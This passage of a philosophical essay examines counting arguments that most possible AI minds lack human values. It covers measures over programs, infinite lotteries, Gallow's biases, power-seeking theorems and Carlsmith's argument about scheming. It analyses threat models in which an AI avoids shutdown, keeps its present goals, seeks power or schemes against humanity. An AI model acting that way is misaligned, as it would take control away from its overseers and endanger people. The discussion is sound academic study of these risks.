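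The two results are compatible because translation changes a program's size. The usual translation into the λ-calculus lengthens a combinatory program by at most a constant factor, but the translated programs make up a share of all λ-programs that approaches zero as size grows. The usual translation in the other direction can turn a λ-program of size n into a combinatory program of size around 3^n. So typical large programs in one language are not translations of typical large programs in the other.

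Measuring size differently can reverse the result within the λ-calculus too. David and colleagues gave variables a size of zero and left other measures as an open question. Bendkowski and colleagues replaced each variable with the number of functions between it and the function it belongs to. They wrote that number as a row of symbols that each add one to the program's size, so referring to a more distant function makes a program longer. Under this measure, the share of strongly normalizing programs tends to zero. But they also counted programs with variables that belong to no function, which David and colleagues did not, so the new measure may not fully explain the reversal.

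| Language | What adds to the size | Programs counted | Share strongly normalizing as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ-calculus (David and colleagues) | Functions and applications | Closed | Tends to 100% |
| λ-calculus (Bendkowski and colleagues) | Every symbol, including those for variables | All | Tends to 0 |
| Combinatory logic (David and colleagues) | Applications | All | Tends to 0 |

A count of small programs can't settle which limit is right, because the share of programs with a given property can change a great deal with size. Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues (2015), in *A natural counting of lambda terms*, counted the closed λ-programs that pass a type check, which tests whether each function receives the kind of input it expects. At size 10, 508 of 895 programs pass, or 57 percent. By size 13 passing programs are no longer a majority, and 23 percent of the roughly five billion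 programs of size 24 pass.

Whether a program stops has little to do with whether it has human values, and nobody has proved a similar theorem about values. A property could also be rare in every notation that people have a good reason to use. But the result shows that most programs can have a property in one notation and lack it in another with the same computing power, and logicians chose these notations for reasons unrelated to the count.

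### Goals over infinitely many worlds

Counting goals instead of programs raises a different problem. We can represent a goal as a function that assigns a number to each possible world. If there are two worlds, a goal is a pair of numbers, or a point on a plane, and we can measure a set of goals by its area. If there are infinitely many worlds, a goal is a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, which has no equivalent of area.

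Area is useful partly because it is shift-invariant, meaning that a shape keeps its size when we move it. Suppose that a countably additive measure on the infinite-dimensional space had this property. Take a ball of radius 1 around some goal, measuring distance by Pythagoras's theorem, and mark a point on each axis 1/2 from the centre. Any two marked points are √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.71, apart. Balls of radius 1/4 around these points therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside the big ball.

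Shift invariance gives all the small balls the same size, and there are infinitely many of them. If that size is positive, the big ball must have infinite size. If it is zero, the whole space has size zero, because a sequence of small balls can cover it. So the measure can't give both balls a finite, positive size, and we can't use it to work out what share of the goals near ours are good. This problem doesn't arise on a plane, because a plane has only two axes on which to mark points.

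We can still put a probability on such a space if we give up shift invariance. For example, we could choose each world's value independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose a goal counts as human if it is within 0.1 of a given ideal human valuation in every world. The probability that a goal is human is then at most 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, for ten worlds, and zero for infinitely many.

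The same calculation gives a probability of zero to the goals within 0.1 of any other goal, including making paperclips, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that most goals are not human. It comes from requiring a match in every world and has nothing to do with human values in particular. The assumption that the values are independent is also hard to defend, because a mind chosen this way would typically value two worlds that differ by one atom as differently as any other two. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who models an agent's desires as points in a space of this kind, also has to choose a measure on it.

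### The same objection in physics

Philosophers had already argued about infinite spaces of possibilities in the debate over fine-tuning. Some physical constants seem to allow life only within a narrow range, and some people conclude that a universe without a designer would be very unlikely to contain life. Timothy McGrew, Lydia McGrew and Eric Vestrup objected in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2001) that this conclusion needs a probability for the narrow range. If a constant could have any positive value, we can divide its possible values into infinitely many stretches of equal length. The stretches can't all be equally probable, for the same reason that programs can't. An even spread is not normalizable, meaning that its probabilities can't add up to 1, so McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup think it supports no conclusion about what is probable.

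They also argued that if every finite range has a probability of zero, then so does a range a billion times as wide, and the narrowness of the original range makes no difference. The same objection applies to the picture of human minds as a tiny dot. If there are infinitely many minds and only finitely many have human values, the minds with human values have a natural density of zero whether there are ten of them or ten billion billion. We therefore couldn't learn anything from their density about how demanding human values are.

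Any machine that people build will have finite memory, so defenders of the claim about minds have a good reason to limit the length of programs. This reply is less readily available in physics. A limit makes equal probabilities possible, but the argument from finite memory doesn't determine which limit or encoding to use. Others have instead questioned the axioms that rule out an even spread.

### Giving up countable additivity

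The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed keeping additivity for finitely many events and dropping it for infinite sequences. Each program can then have probability 0 while the whole list has probability 1. Natural density behaves this way wherever it exists, as David and colleagues note for λ-programs.

Kerkvliet and Meester (2014), in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*, defend this proposal by comparing the whole numbers with the points between 0 and 1. Each point can have zero probability without breaking countable additivity, because no sequence of points covers the interval. Every set of whole numbers is countable, so Kerkvliet and Meester suggest requiring additivity only for finite collections.

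Once we make this change, "even" can mean several things. *On the probability that two random integers are coprime* (2018) lists three:

- the probability of a set equals its natural density whenever the density exists;
- moving every member of a set one place along the list doesn't change its probability;
- for every whole number k, the k possible remainders after division by k are equally probable.

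The first requirement implies the second, and the second implies the third, but neither implication holds in reverse. Even the first leaves the probabilities of some sets undetermined, such as the set of numbers with an odd number of binary digits.

Kerkvliet and Meester also require probabilities to multiply when we select from a selection. If we keep every second mind on the list and then every tenth of those, the result should have a probability of 1/2 × 1/10, or 1/20. They require this for any first selection that has a natural density. Together with two technical conditions, this requirement fixes a unique probability for some sets that have no natural density. We can calculate it by giving each number n a weight of 1/n and finding the limit of the set's share of the total weight as we include more numbers. For the numbers with an odd number of binary digits, the limit is 1/2, because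 the numbers of each binary length have about the same total weight.

This improves on natural density, but it has several drawbacks. Two properties can each have a probability even when their combination has none. For example, there might be a probability that a mind has human values and a probability that it is highly intelligent, but no probability that both are true. We can extend the probabilities to every set, but they are then no longer unique, and the extension requires some form of the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them.

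Giving up countable additivity can also lead to a sure loss in betting. Someone who gives each program a probability of zero should be willing to give away a promise to pay a dollar if program 1 is drawn, another if program 2 is drawn, and so on for the whole list. Each promise looks free, but together they are certain to cost a dollar. Kerkvliet and Meester's probabilities still pass de Finetti's own test of coherence because it covers only finitely many bets at a time.

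The biggest problem for the claim about minds is that the probabilities still depend on the order of the list. Kerkvliet and Meester's probabilities agree with natural density, so they give human values 1/10 on the original list of minds and 2/3 on the reordered one. No other finitely additive probability avoids this dependence on order. If reordering the list never changed the probability of an infinite set that leaves out infinitely many minds, all such sets would have the same probability, p. The list can be divided into three such sets. Any two of them together form another such set, so p + p = p and p is zero. But the three sets make up the whole list, so their probabilities have to add up to 1.

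### Infinitesimal probabilities and Norton's alternative

In *Fair infinite lotteries* (2013), Sylvia Wenmackers and Leon Horsten instead give each ticket in an infinite lottery the same infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. The lottery is then fair, and every ticket has some chance of winning. This also resolves the complaint about ranges of different widths, because a set of ten billion tickets is more likely to contain the winner than a set of ten. A finite set of minds with human values would still have only an infinitesimal chance, but a larger set would have a greater chance than a smaller one.

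Wenmackers and Horsten construct these probabilities from a set's share of the first n tickets for every n, using a device called an ultrafilter to decide which values of n count. Half of the first n tickets have odd numbers when n is even, and slightly more than half do when n is odd. The choice of ultrafilter therefore determines whether an odd ticket is exactly as likely to win as an even one or infinitesimally more likely, and nothing about the lottery favours either answer. We again need a form of the axiom of choice to show that a suitable ultrafilter exists. The probabilities also depend on how the tickets are numbered. Where a natural density exists, they differ from it by at most an infinitesimal amount, so they don't prevent the change from 1/10 to 2/3.

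Norton's work on infinite lotteries takes the opposite approach. He holds that a lottery is fair only if renumbering the tickets leaves every outcome's chance unchanged. Renumbering can turn the odd numbers into the multiples of ten, so both sets must have the same chance of containing the winner. The same goes for any other infinite set that leaves out infinitely many tickets. No additive probability can satisfy this condition, so Norton gives up additivity even for two events.

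The chances in his lottery don't depend on the order of the list or on an arbitrary ultrafilter, but most of the sets we might want to compare have the same chance. If infinitely many programs have human values and infinitely many lack them, a program drawn in the lottery has the same chance of having human values as of lacking them. The chances differ only if one of the two groups is finite.

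## Models that state a measure over goals

If a goal is a list of scores for finitely many outcomes, it is a point in a finite-dimensional space, so the lack of a uniform measure on infinite-dimensional spaces is not an obstacle. Several writers on AI describe goals this way and state the measure they use, so we can check what their choices imply.

These models are about instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The argument from mind space needs a claim of this kind, because a mind could lack human values and still be harmless. A superintelligence that only wants to calculate digits of π would be dangerous mainly because it might take the resources people live on to calculate more digits.

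### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. He represents her desires as a function that gives each possible world a number, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her more. A world is a complete way things might turn out, and Gallow assumes there are finitely many. He also includes Sia's choice in each world, so she can care about the choice itself. For example, she might dislike any interruption to her calculation of π, even one that would get her more computers.

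He then spreads probability over these functions, subject to four conditions:

- each world's score has a smooth spread of possible values, so no single value has a positive probability;
- the expected score, μ, is the same for every world;
- a score is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount;
- the scores of some worlds tell us nothing about the scores of others.

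Gallow calls desires "sampled randomly" if they meet these conditions, and many different distributions meet them. For example, one world's score could be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and another's between −1,000 and 1,000. For some results, he also assumes that all the scores have the same normal distribution (a bell curve).

His test for convergence is whether Sia chooses an act with probability above 1/n when she has n acts to choose from. This test is lenient, since with 100 acts, one that she chooses 2 percent of the time passes.

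Gallow proves that in a one-off decision between acts with different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A. Reflecting every score about μ, so that a world that scored 3 above μ now scores 3 below it, reverses every preference between these acts, and the reflected desires are exactly as probable as the originals. Since the chosen act has to beat each alternative, the probability that Sia chooses any particular act in such a decision is at most one half.

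The conditions also have a consequence for human values that Gallow doesn't discuss. Suppose we would score some worlds above μ and the rest below it. For each world, Sia has an independent 1/2 chance of scoring it on the same side of μ as we do. With ten worlds, the probability that she agrees with us about all of them is 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024. This holds for every distribution that meets the four conditions, but the probability is low because we require a match in every world, as in the earlier calculation for goals close to an ideal human valuation. With one good world and one bad one, the probability is 1/4.

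### Three biases

When Sia has three or more acts, one can be the best more often than another, even though neither has an advantage in a direct comparison. An act's expected utility is the average score of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. If all the scores have the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of act A has a standard deviation of

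σ × √(sum of P_A(W)² over all worlds W),

where P_A(W) is the probability that A leads to W. Suppose that A leads to one world for certain, and that B and C could each lead to any of four other worlds with equal probability. The standard deviation is σ for A and σ/2 for B and C. A's expected utility varies more, so A is more often the best act and also more often the worst. It is the best 39.8 percent of the time, compared with 30.1 percent for each of the others. Gallow describes this as a bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

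He also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between prizes a and b, and could first adopt new desires that would make her choose a. Changing her desires is certain to lead to one particular world, while keeping them lets her choose the better of two. If the three worlds' scores have the same distribution, there is a 2/3 chance that the best world is one she reaches by keeping her desires.

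For the same reason, Sia tends to choose options that leave her more options later. In another of Gallow's examples, she can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for the next day's prize. If there are ten prizes and their scores have the same distribution, today's prize has a 10 percent chance of being the best, so she has a 90 percent chance of waiting.

Of these three biases, only the one towards keeping present desires matches an item on Bostrom's list. Gallow warns against treating a bias towards having more choices as a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. More possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play roulette.

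He also distinguishes what would help Sia from what she would pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

### What random sampling assumes

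Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are sampled at random, but does not argue that a real AI's would be. He thinks it is fair to worry that an AI trained for a task might be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other desire, but he sets this worry aside to see what follows from Bostrom's premises. His paper is therefore not evidence that a real AI's goals would resemble a random draw, and someone who rejects random sampling can also reject his three biases.

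He does say that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should avoid a distribution that favours some desires over others. The thesis does not imply this, because it is consistent with an uneven distribution.

Gallow's biases result partly from the assumption that each world's score is drawn independently. Suppose the four worlds that B might lead to are so alike that any agent would score them nearly equally, and the same is true of C. The expected utilities of all three acts then vary by about the same amount, and each act is best about 1/3 of the time. Similarly, if the nine later prizes are nearly identical, the probability of waiting falls from 90 percent to about 50 percent.

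### The exchange over which distribution to use

Gallow published a draft of the paper online under its earlier title, *Instrumental Convergence?* Several readers objected to the independence assumption because similar worlds should usually get similar scores. One suggested a distribution that builds in such similarities.

Another commenter objected that none of Gallow's models contained acts like those on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied that he wanted to prove things about every model rather than a particular one. The commenter answered that his result about pairs of acts can hold in every model without counting against convergence. If 99 of 100 possible plans begin by improving technology, Sia may be equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, and the best plan will still usually begin by improving technology. The commenter is right, and Gallow's own example of waiting for a prize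 has the same structure. Gallow accepted that plans which keep options open benefit from being more numerous, but thought they might also be less likely to be preferred because they leave more to chance.

The commenter then proposed a world in which improving technology doesn't increase the number of later options, but lets each later action change the world more. Neither the number of choices nor the role of chance would then favour the improvement, but the commenter still expected most agents to want it, while conceding that this depends a little on the distribution over desires.

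What an agent is likely to do can depend a great deal on the distribution over its goals. Suppose an agent starts at 0 on a line and has ten turns. On each turn it can move one step left or right, or stay put. On the first turn only, it can instead install an engine that makes each later move ten steps long. If the agent gives an independent random score to every complete sequence of actions, it installs the engine 1/4 of the time, because each of the four opening actions is followed by equally many sequences. If instead the agent only wants to finish as near as possible to a favourite point, and that point is equally likely to be anywhere from −90 to 90, installing the engine is the best opening whenever the point is more than 15 steps away, which is 83 percent of the time. If the point is never more than 10 steps away, installing the engine is almost never best.

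Gallow's rules of rational choice are the same in each version, so the difference comes entirely from the distribution. He asked critics of his distribution which one they would use to interpret the claim that Sia's desires are likely to favour seeking power. That is a fair challenge to anyone who defends a claim about most goals. It has less force against another commenter, who called talk of most goals arbitrary at best and incoherent at worst. This commenter thought the only non-arbitrary measure was the one that actual training induces, and found it far from obvious that this measure favoured dangerous goals.

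### Counting permutations

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use a different method that doesn't require a single distribution over all goals. They study Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite number of states. An agent moves between states by acting, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. They define an agent's power in a state roughly as how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. This average depends on how we weight the reward functions. They acknowledge that if all the weight is on a function that rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state gives the agent the most power.

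To say what "most" reward functions favour without choosing these weights, they rearrange the rewards. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions of it that we can make by giving the same numbers to the states in a different order. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by going left, or go right and eventually reach either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, the orbit has six members:

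| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two cases and survival in four. The same is true if we replace 10, 5 and 0 with any three different numbers. In the definition Turner and Tadepalli use, most reward functions favour one set of outcomes over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first set as favour the second. An orbit is finite, so we can count its members without deciding how much weight the numbers 10, 5 and 0 should have compared with, say, 100, 1 and 0.

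Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, most reward functions in this sense favour one action over another if the first action's options include a copy of the second's. Shutdown leaves an agent with a single option, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

Orbits remove the need for a global uniform measure, but a forecast still requires weights within each orbit. If the two versions in which death is best have a probability of 45 percent each, and the other four have 2.5 percent each, the agent will choose death 90 percent of the time. The count is still four to two in favour of survival. Turning that count into a probability of 2/3 requires assuming that all six versions are equally likely, which is the principle of indifference applied to permutations. The theorem by Turner and colleagues allows any starting distribution over reward functions, but it holds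 for most rearrangements of that distribution, and the distribution we actually have may be an exception.

Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to agents that don't choose optimally. They require only that the decision-making process be retargetable, meaning roughly that we can turn any setting that leads to death into one that leads to survival by swapping some of its parameters. They speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, since a general AI has to be able to take on many tasks. That seems plausible, but the same flexibility would help developers aim an AI at goals that people like, and a count of possible settings doesn't show which ones developers will use.

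### What the theorems establish

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such theorems fall well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. One reason is that the argument for catastrophe requires a wide range of agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, while Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They formally define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to benefit humanity or save the whales could also seek power in this sense.

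Thorstad's next objection is to how the theorems count states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave but where it can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. For an agent that can bring about any outcome, with one shutdown state and two other outcomes, shutdown ranks first in 1/3 of permutations. If four dream states replace the shutdown state, a dream state ranks first in 4/6, or 2/3.

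Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept that agents would enter Dreamland, developers can avert the threat by building a Dreamland. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, they can no longer predict what agents will do by counting states. The original argument that agents avoid shutdown then fails too, because it relied on shutdown being only one state. Defenders could say that shutdown really is one state and that Dreamland artificially divides it, but they would need a rule for when two states count as different, and the theorem doesn't supply one.

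Thorstad also argues that permutations tell us little about how an agent will behave. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. He then adds blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her. The share of permutations in which helping ranks first falls from 1/2 to 1/4, yet he is no more likely to harm her.

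This objection is convincing against anyone who treats the count itself as a forecast. Thorstad goes further and argues that even with imperfect moral learning and training data, a superintelligence could reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But under the orthogonality thesis, an agent could reach that conclusion and not care, so we would also need evidence that training makes an AI want what it judges to be better.

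### Ten outcomes, one of them good

We can apply the same method directly to human values. Suppose an agent ranks ten outcomes with no ties, and one is good by human standards while the other nine are bad. The good outcome comes first in 362,880 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings, or 1/10. This is true whatever numbers the agent attaches to the outcomes, so it seems to show, without a measure over all goals, that most goals are bad.

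Now suppose we merge the nine bad outcomes into one, called "something bad happens". Then there are only two rankings, and the good outcome comes top in one of them. If we instead keep the nine bad outcomes and split the good one into five, perhaps according to how people live in each, a good outcome comes top in 5/14 of the rankings.

| List of outcomes | Good | Bad | Share of rankings with a good outcome on top |
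|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Bad outcomes merged | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Good outcome split into five | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| Good outcome split into ten | 10 | 9 | 53% |

The rows differ only in the list, while the world and the agent's options stay the same. As with the earlier lists of goals, the share depends on how the entries are divided, so defining the outcomes has the same effect as choosing a measure. Checking more orbits won't reveal the problem, because every orbit built from the same list gives the same share.

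The share also depends on how closely an agent's ranking has to match ours. With the original ten outcomes, the good one is among the top three in 3/10 of the rankings. It comes above any particular bad outcome, such as human extinction, in half of them. If the agent must rank all ten as we do, only one ranking in 3,628,800 qualifies.

A defender could try to settle the list of outcomes by appealing to physics and counting every arrangement of atoms separately. Hardly any arrangements contain flourishing people, and hardly any are full of paperclips, so either kind would come top in only a tiny share of the rankings. Almost every ranking would put some disordered arrangement with no short description first. Most minds would lack human values by this count, but they would also have aims that nobody expects a real AI to have. A weighting that favoured goals with short descriptions would give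 such minds very little weight.

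## Testing whether the verdict survives other weightings

People who say that most possible minds lack human values can try many weightings and see whether the verdict stays the same, without having to choose one as correct.

### Small under every reasonable measure

In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the defender claimed that human values are rare "for all measures that seem reasonable". The defender also thinks that aiming for something easier, such as an AI that defers to people, doesn't help, because nothing we know about how neural networks learn favours that either.

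A claim about every reasonable weighting, unlike a claim about most of them, doesn't need the measure on measures that started Shackel's regress. Suppose one weighting gives human values a share of 1 percent and another gives them 30 percent. Any average of the two lies between 1 and 30 percent, however we divide our trust between them. So if every weighting on a list gives human values a share below one half, every average of those weightings does too. The defender still has to say which weightings are on the list and why.

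A defender offered a second argument in an online exchange in May 2026, asking whether people who reject counting should give a 50 percent chance to a superintelligence that spends its time building anime cat-girls. Under any weighting, the probabilities of mutually exclusive aims add up to at most 1. If we list 1,000 such aims, at most nine can each have a probability above 10 percent. Most narrow aims must therefore have small probabilities, and ignorance gives us no reason to make an exception for human values.

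This argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a particular measure. However, it only shows that most aims on the list are improbable, and human values might be one of the few exceptions. Developers are trying to produce roughly those values, so they aren't a random pick from the list. The sceptic in the exchange replied that ignorance doesn't justify 50 percent for cat-girls either, and that cat-girls are unlikely because of what we know about AI companies and their incentives. The same kind of knowledge is relevant to how likely human values are.

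### Carlsmith's looser argument

Carlsmith's "hazy" counting argument requires less agreement between weightings. In a reply to Belrose and Pope, he imagines a superintelligent AI that has just finished training on varied, long tasks. It understands its situation in detail, and it earns high reward because it is pursuing some goal. Carlsmith isn't sure which goals training favours, but sees no strong reason to think it favours the non-scheming ones. Since far more goals seem compatible with scheming, he concludes that we should be pretty worried.

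Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob ate on Saturday, knowing only that his city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Strict indifference between restaurants gives Chinese food a probability of 1,000/1,101, or about 91 percent. Carlsmith claims only that the probability should be "hefty", and that it would be strange to feel confident that Bob ate somewhere else.

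The example is persuasive partly because restaurants need customers. A city can support 1,000 Chinese restaurants only if many people eat at them, so the count is evidence about what people like Bob choose. The number of possible goals that would lead to scheming isn't evidence of this kind, because any goal we can describe gets counted.

Carlsmith has other examples that avoid this difficulty. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems right to give a low probability to Mortimer P. Snodgrass being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to work like a fair die. Carlsmith reasonably asks critics of indifference to explain such cases before they reject similar reasoning about AI. Part of the answer is that everyone counts residents in the same way, whereas people can divide goals as finely as they like.

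The hazy argument is strongest as a claim about uncertainty over weightings. If we give 30 percent credence to the view that the right weighting makes schemers at least half of the candidates, the overall probability of a schemer is at least 15 percent, whatever the other weightings imply. But if we also give 30 percent credence to weightings that make at least half of the candidates benign, the probability of a benign AI is at least 15 percent too. This reasoning supports taking the danger seriously, but it can't show that a bad outcome is nearly certain.

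Carlsmith accepts that similar reasoning would have given substantial weight to the possibility that networks merely memorize, which is Belrose and Pope's example, and thinks this would have been reasonable before anyone had evidence. Suppose that Bob's city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that he played golf last week. Counting leisure venues misled us, but Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our guess about the restaurant much. Seeing Bob seek out Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants should change it more. Carlsmith says that if Belrose and Pope have that kind of evidence about training, it matters far more than the merits of the principle of indifference, and he would be happy to give counting arguments less attention.

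### How far a weighting has to move

None of these writers calculates how different a weighting would have to be to reverse the verdict, but we can work it out. Let μ be a reference measure, scaled so that the whole space M has size 1, and let the minds with human values, H, have a share of 2^−k. Let ν be another weighting, which gives H a share of 1/2. Averaged over H, ν is denser than μ by a factor of

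(1/2) / 2^−k = 2^(k−1).

Some part of H must be at least as dense as the average, so ν is at least 2^(k−1) times as dense as μ somewhere in H.

We can also measure the difference over the whole space. The relative entropy of ν to μ is the sum, over all minds x, of

ν(x) × log₂(ν(x)/μ(x)).

It is the average number of bits per mind that we would waste if we designed the most efficient code for minds drawn from μ and then used it for minds drawn from ν. Merging minds into groups can never increase the relative entropy. If we merge them into two groups, H and everything else, we therefore get a lower bound:

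½ log₂(½ / 2^−k) + ½ log₂(½ / (1 − 2^−k)) ≥ k/2 − 1.

The first term equals (k − 1)/2, and the second is at least −1/2. If k is 100, human values have a share of about 1 in 10^30 under μ, and any weighting that gives them 1/2 has a relative entropy to μ of at least 49 bits. The same method works for other shares:

| Share of human values under ν | Smallest possible peak of ν relative to μ | Smallest possible relative entropy |
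|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 × 10^28 | 0.9 bits |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10^29 | 9.5 bits |
| 50% | 6.3 × 10^29 | 49 bits |
| 90% | 1.1 × 10^30 | 89.5 bits |

The defence is that any weighting that makes human values common must be enormously denser than μ in one small region, and we can fairly ask for a reason. But raising the share of minds with human values from 1 in 10^30 to 1 percent takes a change of less than one bit, because 99 percent of the weight can stay as it was. Two weightings can therefore be that close and still differ by a factor of 10^28 in this share. The claim that most minds lack human values is much more robust to changes in the weighting than the claim that minds with human values are vanishingly rare.

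### The choice of reference measure

The bound compares two weightings but doesn't show which one is odd. If the artificial programming language runs a benevolent mind unless a string begins with a hundred zeros, instead of ten, minds without human values have a share of at most 2^−100. With this language as the basis for the reference measure, a weighting that gives them 1/2 has a relative entropy of at least 49 bits, and anyone who believes such minds are common has to justify that weighting.

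Defenders can answer that this language is rigged, since its definition contains a complete benevolent mind. In the May 2026 exchange, the defender argued that friendly minds become common only if someone builds a lot of specific information into the weighting. For weightings by program length, a standard result supports this answer. Suppose we can run any program of language B in language A by putting a c-bit translator in front of it. Each program then becomes c bits longer, so the weight of any group of minds in A is at least 2^−c times its weight in B. If human values have a weight of 2^−100 in A and 1/2 in B, the translator must be at least 99 bits long.

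So two languages with a short translator can't disagree completely about a very small group. But translators between practical programming languages usually take thousands of bits, so the result guarantees little unless k is also in the thousands. Nobody has calculated k for human values in any language. The defender in the exchange suggested a chance of 1 in 10^9999 that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, but described this as the first number that came to mind. It corresponds to a k of about 33,000.

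Two weightings can also be far apart even if neither refers to human values. For the mind with two aims, the share of human values was 1.1, 10.1 or 91.0 percent, depending on the description. The 1.1 and 91.0 percent figures came from spreading weight evenly over one ratio or the other, and the relative entropy between those two weightings is 6.9 bits. Suppose a mind makes seven independent trade-offs like this one, and counts as having human values only if it gives a weight of at least 0.9 to the human side of all seven. The share is about 1 in 44 trillion if we spread weight evenly over the first ratio for every trade-off, and 51.7 percent if we use the other ratio. The relative entropies of independent parts add up, so these two weightings are about 49 bits apart, although each is an even spread over simple ratios.

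A defender could reply that the second weighting puts the human side on top of all seven ratios. If we invert one of them, the share falls to 0.6 percent. There are 128 ways to choose which side goes on top, and only one gives human values a majority. This is a good reason to look for an explanation when all seven ratios point the same way, but it doesn't justify giving that arrangement a probability of 1/128, because a common cause, such as training on human writing, could push all seven trade-offs in the same direction.

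### Counting the weightings

The defender in the May 2026 exchange also argued that, of the many spaces over which we could spread our uncertainty, almost none give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The sceptic rightly called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Saying "almost none" requires a measure over the possible spaces, and choosing that measure brings back Shackel's regress.

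The defender then imagined a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) with a quadrillion layers, and considered every possible setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of these settings would presumably produce a superintelligence, and the defender expected a vanishingly small fraction of those superintelligences to be friendly. This is an improvement because it specifies a population and a measure, and the sceptic accepted it as a more reasonable starting point, but neither of them could calculate the fraction. The sceptic also warned that sorting such minds by whether their goals are friendly can distort their proportions, as a flat map can make Greenland look almost as big as Africa.

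Even if we are nearly certain about the weighting, a little doubt can largely determine the result. Suppose we have 99 percent confidence in a weighting that gives human values a share of 2^−100 and 1 percent confidence in one that gives them 1/2. The average share is about 0.5 percent, which is still small but about 6 × 10^27 times as large as 2^−100. To keep the average below one in a million, our confidence in the second weighting would have to be less than about two in a million. If Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "vanishingly unlikely" rested on a count, it would therefore need an argument that rules out favourable weightings almost completely.

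The sceptic preferred not to put a single number on such questions. The defender offered a bet on a separate world whose fate doesn't affect us. We receive a billion dollars if superintelligence spares everyone there, and pay one cent if it doesn't. Refusing seems absurd, and the defender took this to show that everyone has some implied probability. But accepting only commits us to a probability of survival above about 1 in 100 billion. The sceptic admitted to having implied probabilities of a sort, but said they were too imprecise to justify bets near even odds.

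### Rare traits that turn up anyway

A trait can be rare in a space and still be common among the things that a process selects from it. In the sceptic's example, only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, since most would produce something more like a blob of brain tissue. Yet many animals that intelligent have legs, because natural selection favoured legs. The sceptic thinks we don't know how hard it is to set up a process that favours "don't kill us" in the same way.

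Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, similarly compares counting arguments about AI to creationist calculations that put the odds of a working biological structure arising by chance at, for example, 1 in 10^77. These calculations assume that all the information had to arrive at once, but evolution modifies what already exists. The proteins with which we see red and green are about 96 percent similar, so the green one is fairly easy to get by modifying the red one, though it would be very hard to get from scratch. Gyges argues that AI developers also start from existing systems and human data instead of drawing minds at random.

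Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Caballero and colleagues in which a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums and 19,999 possible answers, so a huge number of functions fit all the examples. If we weight those functions equally, the share that get more than half of the other sums right is roughly 2 to the power of −614 million. The network still learned to answer sums it hadn't seen.

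One commenter replied that we should count networks instead of functions, because more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. This correction is sensible, and it also suggests a way to test any weighting, which is to check whether it makes ordinary successes of training look impossible. An even spread over functions does, so it shouldn't count as a reasonable measure for trained AIs. Any replacement has to pass the same test before we trust what it implies about human values.

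Counting possible networks may not show which kind training will produce. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks had near-perfect scores in training but scored below 53 percent on new examples, where guessing would give 50 percent. Belrose and Pope report that these bad networks usually lie close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, one of which scored 98.5 percent. Ordinary training still doesn't produce the bad networks, so either they fill little of the surrounding space, or training doesn't select networks in proportion to the space they fill.

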